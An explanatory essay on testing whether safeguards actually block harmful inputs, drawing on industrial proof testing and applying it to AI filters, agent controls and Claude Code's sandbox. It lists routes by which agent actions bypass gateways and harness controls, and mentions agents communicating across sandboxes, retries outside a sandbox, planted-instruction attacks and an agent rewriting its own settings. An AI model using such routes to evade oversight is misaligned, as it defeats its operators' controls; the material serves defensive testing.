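Suppose a company runs an AI chemistry tutor with a filter that should block requests for help making chemical weapons. The tester prepares a private marker, which the company has added to the filter's rules, and several real requests that the filter should block. Each request plainly asks for instructions to make a different well-known chemical weapon, in the kind of language students use with the tutor.

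Each request that should be refused has two harmless near neighbours. One replaces only the weapon in the sentence with an everyday product. The other names the weapon but asks for a fact found in any encyclopedia, such as which treaty bans it. The marker's near neighbour is a copy with one character changed.

The tester also has to establish what stopped each request. Many models will refuse to give instructions for a chemical weapon even when no filter is running, so a tester who reads only the text could mistake the model's refusal for a working filter. On Anthropic's service, a refusal by the classifiers carries the "refusal" code, while a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. The marker makes confusing the two less likely, because a model is unlikely to refuse a random string.

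Refusals from Anthropic's newer models usually include the policy area that led to them, which helps the tester check whether the filter blocked a request for the right reason. The named areas include biology and cyberattacks but not chemistry, so the tester should first record what a working filter returns for each request. Developers can also set the service to pass refused requests to another model automatically. The tester should turn this feature off or read the record of each attempt, because an answer from the second model could otherwise make it look as if the filter had let the request through.

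The table counts a request as stopped only if the filter stopped it.

| Marker | Refusable requests | Near neighbours | Likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | All stopped | All let through | The filter is connected and recognises plain cases |
| Stopped | All let through | All let through | The marker rule works, but the classifier or its policy is missing |
| Let through | All stopped | All let through | The filter works, but the marker rule is missing or something removes the marker on the way |
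| Stopped | All stopped | All stopped | The filter blocks everything, or the system reports errors as refusals |
| Let through | All let through | All let through | The filter is off, not connected or set to log only |
| Stopped | All stopped | Only those that name a weapon stopped | The filter reacts to names, whatever the question |
| Stopped | Some stopped | All let through | Part of the policy is missing, or some requests are too hard for this test |

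A tester who sent only the marker would pass the system in the second row, even though that system would give any student a weapon recipe unless the model itself declined. In the third row, the filter works, but the test is broken. A test based on Anthropic's string would have broken in this way after the company disabled the string.

The sixth row could mean that the classifier has failed and a simple list of forbidden words has replaced it. Such a list blocks every request that should be refused and names its weapon, so the change shows only when the list also blocks harmless questions about the same weapons.

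The last row has two possible explanations, and the tester can tell them apart by sending the same requests to a copy of the filter that is known to work. If that copy blocks all the requests, the fault is in the installation. If it lets the same ones through, those requests are too hard for a start-up test, and the tester should replace them with plainer ones.

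## Sending the test through the path real traffic takes

Even a well-chosen input can give a false pass if it reaches the safeguard by a route that real inputs do not take. Suppose the tester of the chemistry tutor sends the weapon requests directly to the filter, through a connection that only the filter's developers use, and the filter blocks them all. Students' questions go from a web page to a server, which should send each one to the filter. If the server skips that step, the test still passes even though students are using an unfiltered tutor.

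Where the tester looks for the result matters just as much, since the server may fail to act on the filter's decision. A test can reveal only faults between the point where the input enters and the point where the tester observes the result. The tester should therefore type the request into the student's page and check whether a recipe appears there. Likewise, the firewall script for coding agents sends its request to example.com from inside the container, because the same request from the developer's own machine would not pass through the firewall.

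### From the sensor to the valve

Engineers in process plants divide a safeguard into three parts. A sensor measures something, such as the level of liquid in a tank. The logic, which may be a small computer or a set of relays, decides whether the reading is dangerous. The final element, usually a valve or switch, then acts, for example by cutting off flow into the tank.

The most convincing test would fill the tank until the sensor responded and confirm that the flow stopped. But this brings the tank close to the overflow that the safeguard exists to prevent, so plants often use a less realistic test. An article in Operations Engineer by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body that publishes a guide to proof testing, ranks the options for sensors. The best test uses the plant's own fluid under working conditions. The next best injects a substitute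 fluid. The third sets the sensor to simulate a dangerous reading. The least realistic test feeds an electrical signal into the wire that leaves the sensor, so it may not involve the sensor at all.

EEMUA ranks valve tests in a similar way, with the highest rank going to a test in which the safeguard actually stops the flow. A full-travel test moves the valve through its whole range while the plant is shut down or the fluid takes another route. A partial-travel test moves the valve only a little, so the plant can keep running.

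Each step down the ranking misses some faults. The narrow pipe that connects a sensor to the process can become blocked, but a test that sends a signal into the sensor's wire would still pass. A valve can move without closing fully, but a partial-travel test would still pass. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) lists failures to check for these two faults among the reasons proof tests are incomplete.

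HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses invented figures to show how much an untested part can matter. A valve develops dangerous faults at a rate of 0.016 a year, and the plant can test it fully only every four years. On average, a fault goes undetected for about half that interval, so the average probability that the valve will not work when needed is about 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2, or 3.2%.

A partial-travel test every three months reveals the faults that make up 0.009 of the 0.016, such as a valve that sticks open. The remaining 0.007 comes from faults that only the four-yearly test reveals, such as a valve that does not fully close. The probability falls to about 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would lower it only to about 1.4%, nearly all of it from faults that the partial test cannot reveal. Similarly, a start-up test cannot reveal faults in a part of the path it never uses, even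 if it runs many times a day.

Some parts cannot be tested in the ordinary way. HSE gives the example of canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a test would destroy. EEMUA advises finding another way to reveal the failures a test misses, if necessary at longer intervals while the plant is shut down. Anyone who relies on a quick start-up test should likewise record which parts it leaves out, so that somebody tests them another way.

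A test that checks only the final result can also miss a fault when the safeguard has redundant parts. If either of two relays can close a valve, the valve still closes after one relay has failed. EEMUA therefore recommends testing every path through such equipment. Suppose the chemistry tutor has two filters, and a request must pass both. A refusal on the student's page shows only that at least one filter works. To check both, the tester has to read each filter's record for that request, or switch off one filter at a time in an isolated copy of the tutor.

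### Where separate tests fail to meet

When no single test can cover the whole chain, engineers test it in sections. This works only if the sections overlap. Otherwise, each test can pass while a part between them remains untested.

The Duane Arnold nuclear plant used a two-phase test to check the control logic of two systems that supply cooling water to the reactor. In the first phase, staff isolated or blocked certain relay contacts while testing the relay that starts the system. In the second phase, they bypassed the same contacts with temporary connections. Both phases could have succeeded even if the contacts had been unable to carry a signal, a failure that could have disabled either cooling system. *Inadequate Testing of Relay Contacts in Safety-Related Logic Systems* (1988), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how NRC inspectors found the problem. The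 plant's specifications required a test of "all relays and contacts", but the operator had apparently taken this to exclude relay contacts. The NRC took enforcement action, and the operator began a programme to show that the logic worked all the way from the sensor to the device it controls.

Other plants had similar problems. The NRC sent out four more notices about inadequate tests by 1993 and another in March 1995, after events at five sites. The NRC's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits (Generic Letter 96-01)* (1996) then asked every company with a licence to operate or build a power reactor in the United States to review its test procedures, and required a written response.

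The letter's main example is the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan. In July 1994 its operator, Detroit Edison, reviewed the tests of the logic that starts the pumps for removing leftover heat from the reactor. One procedure covered part of the electrical equipment and another covered the instruments and control logic. Neither tested the conductors connecting these parts, so both tests could have passed even if a conductor was broken.

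The procedures also left out a known-bad input. They never tested whether a circuit breaker would stay open, as it must, when the voltage was too low.

Detroit Edison continued the review until November and found more gaps. Several signals could start an emergency diesel generator, but staff had not tested each one separately. Another test did not show whether a cooling-water system had started because the load sequencer (the device that brings equipment onto the power supply in order) signalled it to or because pressure in another system was low. The chemistry tutor presents the same problem, since a refusal may come from the filter or from the model.

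The NRC knew of no case in which one of these gaps had left a safety system unavailable during a real event. It thought the tests had probably omitted only very small portions of the circuits, and in most cases the circuits worked once the plants tested them properly. It still considered the problem significant, because an essential part could stay broken for a long time without anyone knowing. The letter is good evidence that trained staff with detailed procedures can leave gaps in tests for years, but much weaker evidence of how often a gap conceals a broken part.

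The NRC asked operators to compare the wiring diagrams with the test procedures and confirm that the tests covered every part of the circuits, including parallel routes, bypasses and the interlocks that hold equipment back. Detroit Edison also began making drawings that showed where its electrical tests overlapped. A definition in one set of reactor specifications held by the NRC allows staff to test in overlapping steps and to inject signals "as close to the sensors as practicable". Under this definition, a complete test may be impossible, but testers may not start halfway down the chain merely because it is convenient.

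Software tests leave the same kind of gap when a developer replaces part of the system with a stand-in. Suppose one test sends a weapon request to the chemistry filter and confirms that the filter returns "blocked". A second test gives the server a made-up verdict, "block", and confirms that the server withholds the answer. Both tests pass, but the server does not recognise "blocked", so in real use it shows the answer. The second test should use the verdict that the filter returned in the first, so that it checks whether the server recognises the filter's actual output.

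In its letter, the NRC reminds operators to test any modification fully rather than rely on routine tests to confirm that it works. A routine test follows the path that existed when the test was written. If the company behind the chemistry tutor adds a phone app that connects to a different server, the test on the web page will keep passing whether or not the app's requests reach the filter.

### Fifteen routes for an agent's actions

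The chemistry tutor can do harm only through the text it shows, so the tester knows to check that text. An AI agent that runs commands can change things in many ways, and a control in one place will miss some of those changes. *guardscope*, a measurement framework published in November 2026, aims to determine which actions a control checks.

It lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. They start in the harness, the program that surrounds the model and carries out its requests. Many harnesses also use tool servers, separate programs that offer functions such as searching a database. The control can sit inside the harness or in a gateway that checks traffic between the harness and the tool servers. It can also sit in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to use files and networks.

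| How the action takes effect | What checks it outside the kernel |
|---|---|
| A tool inside the harness changes only data in memory | Harness |
| A tool inside the harness uses a file or network connection directly | Nothing |
| The harness starts another program and waits for it to finish | Harness |
| The harness, or a program it started, connects directly to the network | Nothing, but a block on outgoing traffic prevents it |
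| The agent's code contacts a local helper program, which acts or passes the request on | Nothing |
| The harness calls a tool server over HTTP, the web's usual protocol | Gateway or harness |
| The harness calls a local tool server through its standard input and output | Harness, or a gateway that also carries local calls |
| The harness calls a local tool server through another local channel | Harness, or a gateway that also carries local calls |
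| A tool calls a tool server itself | Gateway, if the inner call goes through it |
| The harness delegates work to another agent | Depends on whether that agent shares the same checks |
| The harness gives a job to a scheduler or background service | Nothing |
| A program keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended | Nothing |
| The harness acts on the model's text without any tool call | Nothing, but a block on outgoing traffic can stop network effects |
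| The harness sends a tool server a request other than a tool call | Gateway, if it examines such requests |
| A tool server sends a request back to the harness | Nothing |

*guardscope* compares eight arrangements, one of which has no control at all. Three put the control in a gateway. The simplest checks only tool calls made over HTTP, the second adds a block on direct connections to the outside, and the third also sends calls to local tool servers through the gateway. Another three put the control inside the harness, using permissions, permissions combined with a gateway, or an engine that applies written rules to each tool call. The eighth puts the control in the kernel.

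For each route and arrangement, *guardscope* works out from the design whether the action would cross a checkpoint. If it would, the action counts as checked. If a mechanism outside the policy, such as a rule against outgoing traffic, blocks the action, it counts as prevented. Otherwise the action bypasses the control. Not counting routes where the result depends on the installation, a gateway checks one route, or three if local calls also go through it. Each arrangement inside the harness checks five. A control in the kernel could check 13, but it would have less information about each action. It can detect that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool requested it.

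By this analysis, five of the 15 routes bypass every arrangement outside the kernel. They are direct operations by a tool inside the harness, requests through a local helper, jobs for a scheduler, programs that outlive their tool call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Combining the arrangements still leaves these routes unchecked, because none of the checkpoints is on them. Adding a gateway to permissions, for example, gives the operator more information about some calls but leaves the number of checked routes at five. Adding a block on outgoing traffic would still be worthwhile, since it prevents direct network connections that the harness misses.

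The first of the five routes is open to dispute. *guardscope* gives Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example, but Anthropic documents permission rules for those tools, so Claude Code's harness seems to check at least some direct operations. An operator should therefore test each route in the table to find out whether the installed control covers it.

Agents may also find routes that nobody thought to list. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated with one another during an OpenAI evaluation (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

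### A gate that waits for a refusal

*guardscope* also tests real controls, and each run begins with a start-up blocking test that it calls a readiness gate. The test program sends one action that the control's policy must deny. The run goes ahead only if the control refuses the action and a record of the denial arrives in the log the program is collecting.

The gate is needed because a container can start before the control inside it starts enforcing. Actions sent during that interval would go through unchecked, which would wrongly make it look as if the control could not check them. The gate requires a log entry as well as a refusal because the measurement depends on the log. If the control refused actions but its records never arrived, a checked action could look like a bypass.

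The gate tests a forbidden action without also testing one that is known to be allowed. The run makes up for this because it includes actions that the control should allow.

After the gate, the program has the harness carry out 15 prepared actions without a model, so every run is the same. There are also 15 routes, but the actions use only four of them: HTTP tool calls, calls through a local server's standard input and output, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. Meanwhile, a separate sensor records activity in the kernel, where the harm would occur. *guardscope* treats the kernel record as the truth and checks the control's log against it. When the control reports that it denied an action, the program checks that the kernel record contains no trace of that action.

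Each run that combined the harness's permissions with a gateway had to pass the readiness gate first. The controls then checked all seven tool calls, but in every run the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials, took effect without any check. A self-test of this system could use a forbidden tool call as its known-bad input, and the control would block it, but the test would not show that the agent could read a password file by another route.

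As the analysis predicted, the two direct network actions failed when outgoing traffic was blocked. The kernel record confirmed both failures.

The kernel control performed much worse than its position would allow. *guardscope* tested ActPlane, which attaches to chosen points in the kernel, called hooks. ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions and denied one of those seven, ending a program as it started. It missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls and a network message sent by a method its hooks did not cover. *guardscope* counts these runs as confirming its analysis, on the grounds that a kernel control can check a route only if it has a hook there. This is fair, but it makes the figure of 13 routes an upper limit rather than a forecast for any real product.

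ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions tested. An operating-system update could therefore leave a machine without its kernel control, so the blocking test is worth repeating after every update.

The results for the other 11 routes come from analysis alone. The researchers compiled the list of routes through discussion with two AI models, and they do not prove that it is complete. They compared two harnesses only in the simplest gateway arrangement, where the results were identical. The kernel record omits the content of messages and mixes the agent's activity with that of other programs on the machine.

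"Checked" means only that the action crossed a point where the control could examine it, not that the control judged it correctly. A control with a badly written policy could check all 15 routes and allow every harmful action. An operator therefore needs to send a plainly forbidden action through each route to learn whether the control is there and refuses it.

### Who has to issue the command

In Claude Code, whether a command runs inside the sandbox can depend on who issues it. To check the sandbox manually, the user has the model try to create a file in the home directory, which should fail. The user can also run a command directly by typing it after an exclamation mark, but Anthropic warns that such a command usually runs outside the sandbox and so does not test it. The file would then appear even if the sandbox worked, and the user might look for a fault that did not exist.

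The file can also appear because the model may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises the user to decline this retry during the check, since the aim is to find out whether the sandbox itself works. But in the mode that skips permission prompts, the retry normally goes ahead without asking, so a forbidden command could run outside the sandbox while the agent works unattended. A tester who wants to know whether the whole system stops the command should therefore run the check with the settings the agent will use. If the file appears after a retry, the system has failed the test even though the sandbox blocked the first attempt. A separate setting turns these retries off.

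The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The model's built-in file and web tools run outside it under their own permission rules, so a sandbox setting that stops shell commands from reading a file does not stop the built-in reading tool. Local tool servers run with the user's full access, and administrators can exempt chosen commands from the sandbox.

A test that uses only shell commands therefore leaves several routes untried. To check whether a secret file is protected, the tester can put a harmless decoy in the same folder, under the same rules, and ask the model to read it first with a shell command, then with the built-in tool, and then through each local tool server that can open files. The tester should check each result for the decoy's contents, because a model may decline to try, and a refusal doesn't show whether the sandbox would have blocked the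 read.

Anthropic also describes reducing the number of routes by running the whole Claude Code program inside a container or virtual machine. The built-in tools, local tool servers and shell commands then share one outer boundary. The tester still has to confirm that each runs inside it, since a tool server on another machine would remain outside.

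## Making permission to start depend on the result

Nobody saw the commit scanner's error message in time. A start gate doesn't rely on someone noticing an error, because the system cannot run until the test has passed. When designing a gate, it helps to list the system's possible states and decide what may move it from one to another.

### Four states

| State | What the system may do | What ends the state |
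|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | A request to start moves it to testing |
| Testing | Only what the test needs | A complete pass moves it to permitted, and any other outcome moves it to locked out |
| Permitted | Its normal work | A normal stop moves it to off, and a fault in the safeguard moves it to locked out |
| Locked out | Nothing except show the reason | A deliberate reset moves it to testing |

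A reset leads back to testing and never straight to permitted, because the person who presses the button may not have repaired anything.

The system should start only if the self-test reports a pass. Under the rule "start unless the test reports a fault", the system would also start when the test program crashes, hangs or never runs, because the program then reports nothing. If a pass is required, all of these count as failed tests, and the designer does not have to foresee each one.

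The gate needs a deadline for the test result, long enough for a slow but working safeguard to pass. It also has to reject old results. Suppose the test program writes "pass" to a file, then crashes the next morning before replacing the file. The gate would then read yesterday's pass. To prevent this, the gate can delete the file before each test, or send the test program a new random number and accept only a result that contains it.

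A missing response is harder to interpret in a blocking test, because a blocked request may not get one. The container's firewall script therefore also requires a response from GitHub. If the safeguard can report a refusal, the gate should wait for that report, as guardscope's readiness gate does. Either way, the test program must report its own result before the deadline.

Lockout matters most for faults that come and go. Many server systems automatically restart a failed program, which helps when the cause was a slow network. But if a faulty filter blocks the test input only half the time, a system allowed three tries has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once and then running with the faulty filter. A designer can allow a retry when the test could not reach the safeguard, but the system should lock out at once if the known-bad input got through.

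### A burner that has to start without a flame

A gas burner has a flame detector. If the flame goes out, the control closes the gas valves, because unburnt gas could otherwise fill the chamber and explode. The most dangerous hidden fault is a detector that signals a flame when there is none, since the control would then leave the gas on.

Fireye's *BurnerPRO* (2023), the manual for a control used on commercial heating and process burners, describes a check for this fault at every start. The sequence runs roughly as follows:

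1. When the power comes on, the control tests its own hardware and software. If nobody cleared the last lockout before the power went off, the control locks out again.
2. Before the fan starts, the detector must report no flame and the airflow switch must report no air. The control also confirms that the main fuel valve is closed.
3. When the building needs heat, the control starts the fan and opens the air damper. The airflow switch must now report air, and the damper must confirm its position.
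4. The fan clears the chamber for 30 to 60 seconds, depending on the model.
5. The damper moves to its low position and the igniter sparks. The detector must still report no flame.
6. The control opens the valve to a small pilot flame. The detector must report this flame within a limit of 2 to 10 seconds, again depending on the model.
7. The main valve opens. If the flame remains, the control hands over to the system that manages the boiler.

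If the detector reports a flame too early, the control keeps the fuel valves closed and locks out. *TM 5-3895-374-24-2*, a technical manual for construction equipment, describes the same response and requires a manual reset.

Before ignition there is no flame, and the control must keep the gas off in that condition, so nobody has to create a known-bad input for this test. The pilot flame then serves as the known-good input. A detector that never signals a flame would pass the checks before ignition but fail the one with the pilot lit. The airflow switch goes through a similar pair of checks, with the fan off and then on.

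The flame checks do not show whether the valves can hold back gas, so some versions of Fireye's control add a leak test. Gas lines commonly have two shutoff valves in a row, and a typical leak test uses the short pipe between them. The control empties this pipe and closes both valves. If the pressure rises, the valve on the supply side is leaking. The control then lets gas into the pipe and closes both valves again. If the pressure falls, the valve on the burner side is leaking.

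The leak test checks blocking directly, since real gas presses on a valve that must stop it. On Fireye's control, a failed test causes lockout. The test runs before the fan clears the chamber unless the installer sets it to run after shutdown. Testing after shutdown shortens the next start but can miss a leak that develops while the burner is idle.

A missing signal also stops the sequence. If the control receives no signal that the damper is in position, or the airflow switch does not detect air, the control locks out after ten minutes. However, if the airflow switch signals air before the fan has started, and the main valve is closed, the control waits indefinitely instead of locking out. The burner stays off, which is safe, but the lockout alarm does not sound, so a person may take longer to find the fault.

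A detector can also get stuck signaling "flame" after a successful start, so some controls keep testing while the burner runs. One from Honeywell tests its flame amplifier every five seconds and shuts the burner down if the amplifier fails.

Other burners may use different sequences and times. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2026), the current international standard for burner controls, leaves the specific values to the standards for each kind of appliance.

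### A breaker that may only give a warning

A ground-fault breaker compares the current that flows out to an appliance with the current that returns. If some is missing, it may be flowing through a person, so the breaker cuts the power.

A broken ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) can keep supplying power without protecting people from electric shock. CPSC, the US regulator for consumer products, pointed out that even if the device trips as it fails, the user can reset it and restore the power. The user would then learn of the fault only by pressing the test button, which few people did. CPSC asked the industry for automatic self-tests, which became compulsory for newly made devices in June 2015, according to Electrical Business' *UL 943 GFCI standard being changed to address auto monitoring*.

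Leviton's *GFCI standards are changing* (2022) quotes UL 943, the North American standard for ground-fault circuit interrupters, which allows three responses to a failed self-test. The device can cut the power and prevent a reset, cut the power and allow a reset subject to the next self-test, or, where another clause permits, give only a visible or audible signal. Leviton sells breakers that prevent a reset and advertises this as an advantage.

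If a breaker fails its self-test and only turns on a small warning light, the appliance keeps running and its user's safety depends on someone noticing the light. This is still better than a breaker that fails without any sign.

Another gap in the self-test is that it must run without opening the contacts that cut the power, because opening them would switch off the refrigerator every time. To check that the self-test works, the testing laboratory damages sample breakers, for example by disconnecting the part that senses the leak. But the laboratory need not consider contacts that have welded together, according to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2020). A breaker with welded contacts could therefore pass its self-test and still be unable to cut the power.

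The rules are stricter for a related device that protects a single appliance. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2018) gives the requirements for models that the user can reset. The self-test must begin within five seconds of power reaching the device, and if it fails, the device must cut the power within another five seconds. The user may be able to reset the device, but only if it tests itself again within five seconds.

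Even this does not make starting strictly depend on the test, because the contacts can already be closed when the power arrives. A faulty device may then supply the appliance for ten seconds or more before it cuts off. To prevent this, the device would have to keep its contacts open until the test had passed.

The self-test may also find a fault in the part that cuts the power. A small electromagnet opens the contacts, and if its coil is broken, the device cannot open them in the usual way. If the coil or the switch that drives it fails, the standard allows the device to give a visible or audible signal instead of cutting the power immediately, or to cut the power when the user next tries to reset it. A designer who wants the power off in every case has to provide a second way to cut it.

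### Machine guards with a separate tester

Machine builders have rules for providing that second way. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety parts of machine controls, sorts designs into categories by how they handle faults. A Category 2 design relies on regular testing. IFA (2017), a report from the German accident insurers' research institute, explains the requirements in the 2015 edition. ISO published a new edition in April 2023 (TÜV Rheinland), so a designer should check the details against it.

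Suppose a press has a light curtain, a row of light beams in front of it. If a hand breaks a beam, a relay opens and cuts the power to the press. Before the press starts, separate test equipment switches off the light for a moment, which has the same effect on the sensor as a hand. The press may start only if the sensor reports an obstruction and the relay opens.

Category 2 requires such a test when the machine starts and before any hazardous situation, such as a new cycle, if the risk assessment calls for it. If the test finds no fault, it allows the machine to run. If it finds one, the test equipment's own output should put the machine into a safe state, and the machine must stay there until someone fixes the fault. In the example, this output could open a second relay.

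The standard sometimes allows a warning instead, but under stricter conditions than the breaker standard. It grades safety functions from *a*, the least demanding, to *e*. Up to grade *c*, a warning alone may be enough, but only if a safe state is not practicable, for example because the contacts of the last switch have welded together. At grade *d*, the highest that Category 2 can reach, the machine must go into the safe state.

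IFA also explains that a designer may use Category 2 only if every part whose failure could disable the safety function can be tested. The breaker's self-test would not meet this condition because it leaves out the contacts.

The part that judges the test result should normally be outside the safeguard, because one fault could otherwise break both. IFA gives a separate watchdog (a device that steps in when another stops responding) as an example. It rejects a watchdog that shares a chip with the safeguard without special separation. It also rejects test equipment that exists only as software and cuts the power through a signal from that same software.

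Software developers can apply the same rule by having a launcher outside the agent's container check the test result and start the agent only if the filter passes. If the filter reports its own result, a crash in the filter may also disable the check that keeps the agent from starting. A separate launcher on the same computer is much better, though still less independent than IFA would want for a dangerous machine.

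### Cryptographic modules and known answers

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and protects keys. US government agencies must use modules that meet the federal standard FIPS 140-3 to encrypt sensitive data. A module has to test itself, and much of that testing consists of known-answer tests.

To test encryption, the module encrypts a fixed message with a fixed key and compares the result with a stored answer. If a single bit differs, the test fails. Under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, these tests ran when the module powered up. FIPS 140-3 lets a module test each algorithm just before first using it. Each algorithm must then pass its own test before use, so the module can start work without testing algorithms it hasn't been asked to use.

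Under FIPS 140-2, a cryptographic module that fails a self-test must enter an error state and signal the error. Mozilla's *VE 09*, part of the documentation for its own cryptographic module, states that a module in this state may not perform any cryptographic operation or send data through its data output. This prevents a module with a faulty encryption routine from sending out a secret it has failed to encrypt. FIPS 140-3 keeps the same principle.

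A known-answer test shows that the module computes correctly, but it tests blocking only if the known answer is a refusal, for example when the module must reject a signature with one bit changed. Apple's goto fail function would have passed any known-answer test that used only valid signatures.

FIPS 140-3 comes closer to requiring a blocking test for modules that can also let data through unencrypted. Such a module has to test the switch between the two modes. It sends data through with encryption on and confirms that the data comes out encrypted, then turns encryption off and confirms that the data comes out unencrypted. A module stuck in the unencrypted mode would fail, even if its encryption routine passed every known-answer test.

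The known-answer tests do not check the ban on output in the error state, which is itself a safeguard. To check it, a developer has to force a self-test to fail and then try to encrypt something with the module. Any start gate has to be checked the same way, by forcing a failure and then trying to start the system.

NIST, the US standards agency, updates the self-test rules as algorithms change. In April 2025 it revised the entries for three algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

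### AI software that starts without its safeguard

Claude Code's sandbox is off until a user turns it on. If the sandbox then cannot start, for example on an unsupported operating system, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. The `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead, and Anthropic suggests it for organisations that require the sandbox as a security gate.

A related option, "strict sandbox mode", is easy to mistake for this one. It stops the model from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox, but it does not stop the program from running commands without the sandbox when the sandbox cannot start. An operator who wants both protections has to turn on both settings.

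Even with `failIfUnavailable` on, the program checks only that the sandbox is available, not that it blocks anything. An operator can add a blocking test with a launch script that runs outside the sandbox. The script starts a short session with the same settings as the real one, except that it turns off retries outside the sandbox. In this session, the model runs a prepared program that tries to create a file in the home directory and then one in the project directory. The sandbox should block the first and allow the second. The script starts the real session only if the project file exists and the home file does not.

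The project file shows that the prepared program ran. Without that file, the script could count a model's refusal to run the program as a block by the sandbox. The script also needs a deadline, and it needs new file names for each test so that a file from an earlier test cannot affect the result.

Some designers choose to fail open even when the safeguard breaks in the middle of a task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built small programs that check an airline-booking agent's proposed changes against the airline's rules, such as which reservations a customer may cancel. Each program compares a change with the current booking and either allows or rejects it. If the program crashes, the system records the error and allows the change. The stated purpose is to keep bugs in the checks from causing new false blocks.

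False blocks were a problem in this system. One of the four checks was right every time it rejected a change, but another was right in only 5% of its rejections. Failing open helps only when a check crashes, so it does not help with a check like the second, which rejects good changes while running normally.

The same experiment suggests that failing open could be harmful. With a cheap model, the checks rejected at least one change in 83 of 250 attempts. Some of those rejections were mistaken, but the agent clearly tried to break the rules often. With a stronger model, the checks rejected at least one change in 43 of 250 attempts. Without the checks, 78% of the cheap model's failures left the booking database wrong and produced no error from the booking tools. If a check crashed, forbidden changes of that kind could go through again, and the only sign would be a log entry about the crash.

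Reddy and colleagues say the checks guarantee on each run that they will block a known forbidden change. With this crash policy, the guarantee holds only while the checks keep working. The policy is reasonable in a benchmark, where no customer loses a flight, but an airline would have to consider whether it could reverse the changes.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system for robots that follow plans from a language model. The operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects and places. One program checks each action against the mission, another checks whether the action is physically safe, and the robot acts only if both accept. If a required field is missing or ambiguous, the system rejects the action or asks for clarification.

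In 240 trials, Chepuri and Srivastava tried to divert two models from their missions with planted instructions. The models followed the instructions in 109 trials, and the mission check rejected all 109 resulting actions. The trials tested the models' plans without running them on a robot or in a simulator. The results support the claim that the check refuses forbidden actions, but they do not show what happens when the check itself crashes.

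### What failing open costs

The case for failing open, or letting the system start even when the test fails, is that a broken safeguard should not also stop the service. Customers may be waiting, and most of their requests are harmless. A gate that often blocks a healthy system also gives people a reason to bypass it. If a healthy system fails its test 1% of the time and starts 20 times a day, staff will face a false lockout about every five days, and someone may soon disable the test.

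Fireye's manual allows technicians to use jumpers, short wires that bypass a switch, for certain tests with the manual fuel valves closed. It warns them to remove the jumpers before operation and not to bypass the safety limits. The warning suggests that people are tempted to bypass the limits, but it doesn't show how often they do.

However, someone usually repairs a stopped system quickly, while a system that fails open may keep running for months, as happened on the contractor platforms where Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off. Comparing the two failures therefore means considering how long each lasts as well as how much harm it does per hour.

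An example with invented figures shows how much the duration of a failure matters. Suppose an hour without service costs $200 and a request the safeguard should stop arrives once every 30 days on average. If the system fails closed or sounds an alarm, staff repair it in two hours. If it fails open silently, nobody notices for 60 days, the longest any failure stayed hidden in Wu's study.

| Response to a broken safeguard | Expected cost if each harmful request costs $1,000 | Expected cost if each harmful request costs $1 million |
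|---|---|---|
| Fail closed, repair in 2 hours | $400 | $400 |
| Fail open with an alarm, repair in 2 hours | About $3 | About $2,800 |
| Fail open silently for 60 days | $2,000 | $2 million |

In the first column, failing open costs far less per hour than stopping the service, but it ends up costing five times as much if the failure is silent. With an alarm that someone responds to, failing open is cheaper. In the second column, failing closed is cheapest even if the alarm works perfectly.

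The example assumes that harmful requests arrive at the same rate whether or not the safeguard works. But an attacker who can crash the safeguard will send harmful requests while it is down. If outsiders can affect the safeguard, failing open lets them bypass it, so the system should fail closed unless the possible harm is small.

When a system fails closed, meaning it stops if its safeguard fails, anyone who can crash the safeguard can stop the service. Anthropic's public refusal string similarly let attackers interrupt programs that read untrusted text. An interruption is usually better than running without a bank's fraud filter or a weapons filter, but it may not be better than running a public help line without its filter for rude words.

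Frequent false lockouts are a reason to repair the test. The tester can choose a more obviously bad input, allow more time for slow responses, or let the system retry after a network error. These changes prevent many of the false lockouts, and the gate can still block a system whose safeguard is broken.

### Who may reset or override the gate

A reset runs the self-test again, while an override lets the system run without passing it. Many people can safely be allowed to reset the system, because one that is still broken will fail again, but far fewer should be allowed to override the test.

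Fireye's control has a reset button and a connection for a remote one. The remote button should be within sight and sound of the burner, so that whoever presses it can tell what the burner does next. If the fault remains after a reset, the control returns to lockout. Pressing either button while the burner is starting or running shuts it down.

The lockout also survives a power cut, so switching the burner off and on does not override it. Software needs the same protection, because a restart erases a lockout record kept only in memory or in a container that the system rebuilds at each start. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a related danger for their robots. If a crash restores an older copy of the mission records, a cancelled mission can become valid again. They suggest storage that keeps its contents through a crash, or counters that can only increase.

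Engineers sometimes need to hold a system partway through its start, for instance to adjust a burner's pilot flame. Fireye provides a check mode for this. During the fan, ignition or pilot stages, the control locks out if someone leaves it in check mode for more than 30 minutes. Once the main flame is burning, check mode ends after two minutes and normal operation resumes. The control continues its safety checks throughout.

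A software override of the self-test should expire automatically after a single start or a short period, record who approved it, and leave the other safeguards on. An environment variable called something like "skip safety test" does none of this, and somebody will eventually leave it set.

One person's approval may not be enough for a dangerous action. AuthGuard-R requires one approval for ordinary actions, two for riskier ones, and more for the most dangerous, such as disabling a safety interlock. An approval covers only the action and mission it names, so permission to enter one restricted room does not extend to others. The language model cannot lower the number of required approvals by describing an action as less risky.

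The system behind the gate should never be able to reset or override it. An AI agent that can edit the gate's settings can remove the gate before the next start. Anthropic warns that this can happen in Claude Code when someone turns off the sandbox's file limits but lets commands run without approval, because a command could then write to the program's settings file and give itself wider access the next time it runs.

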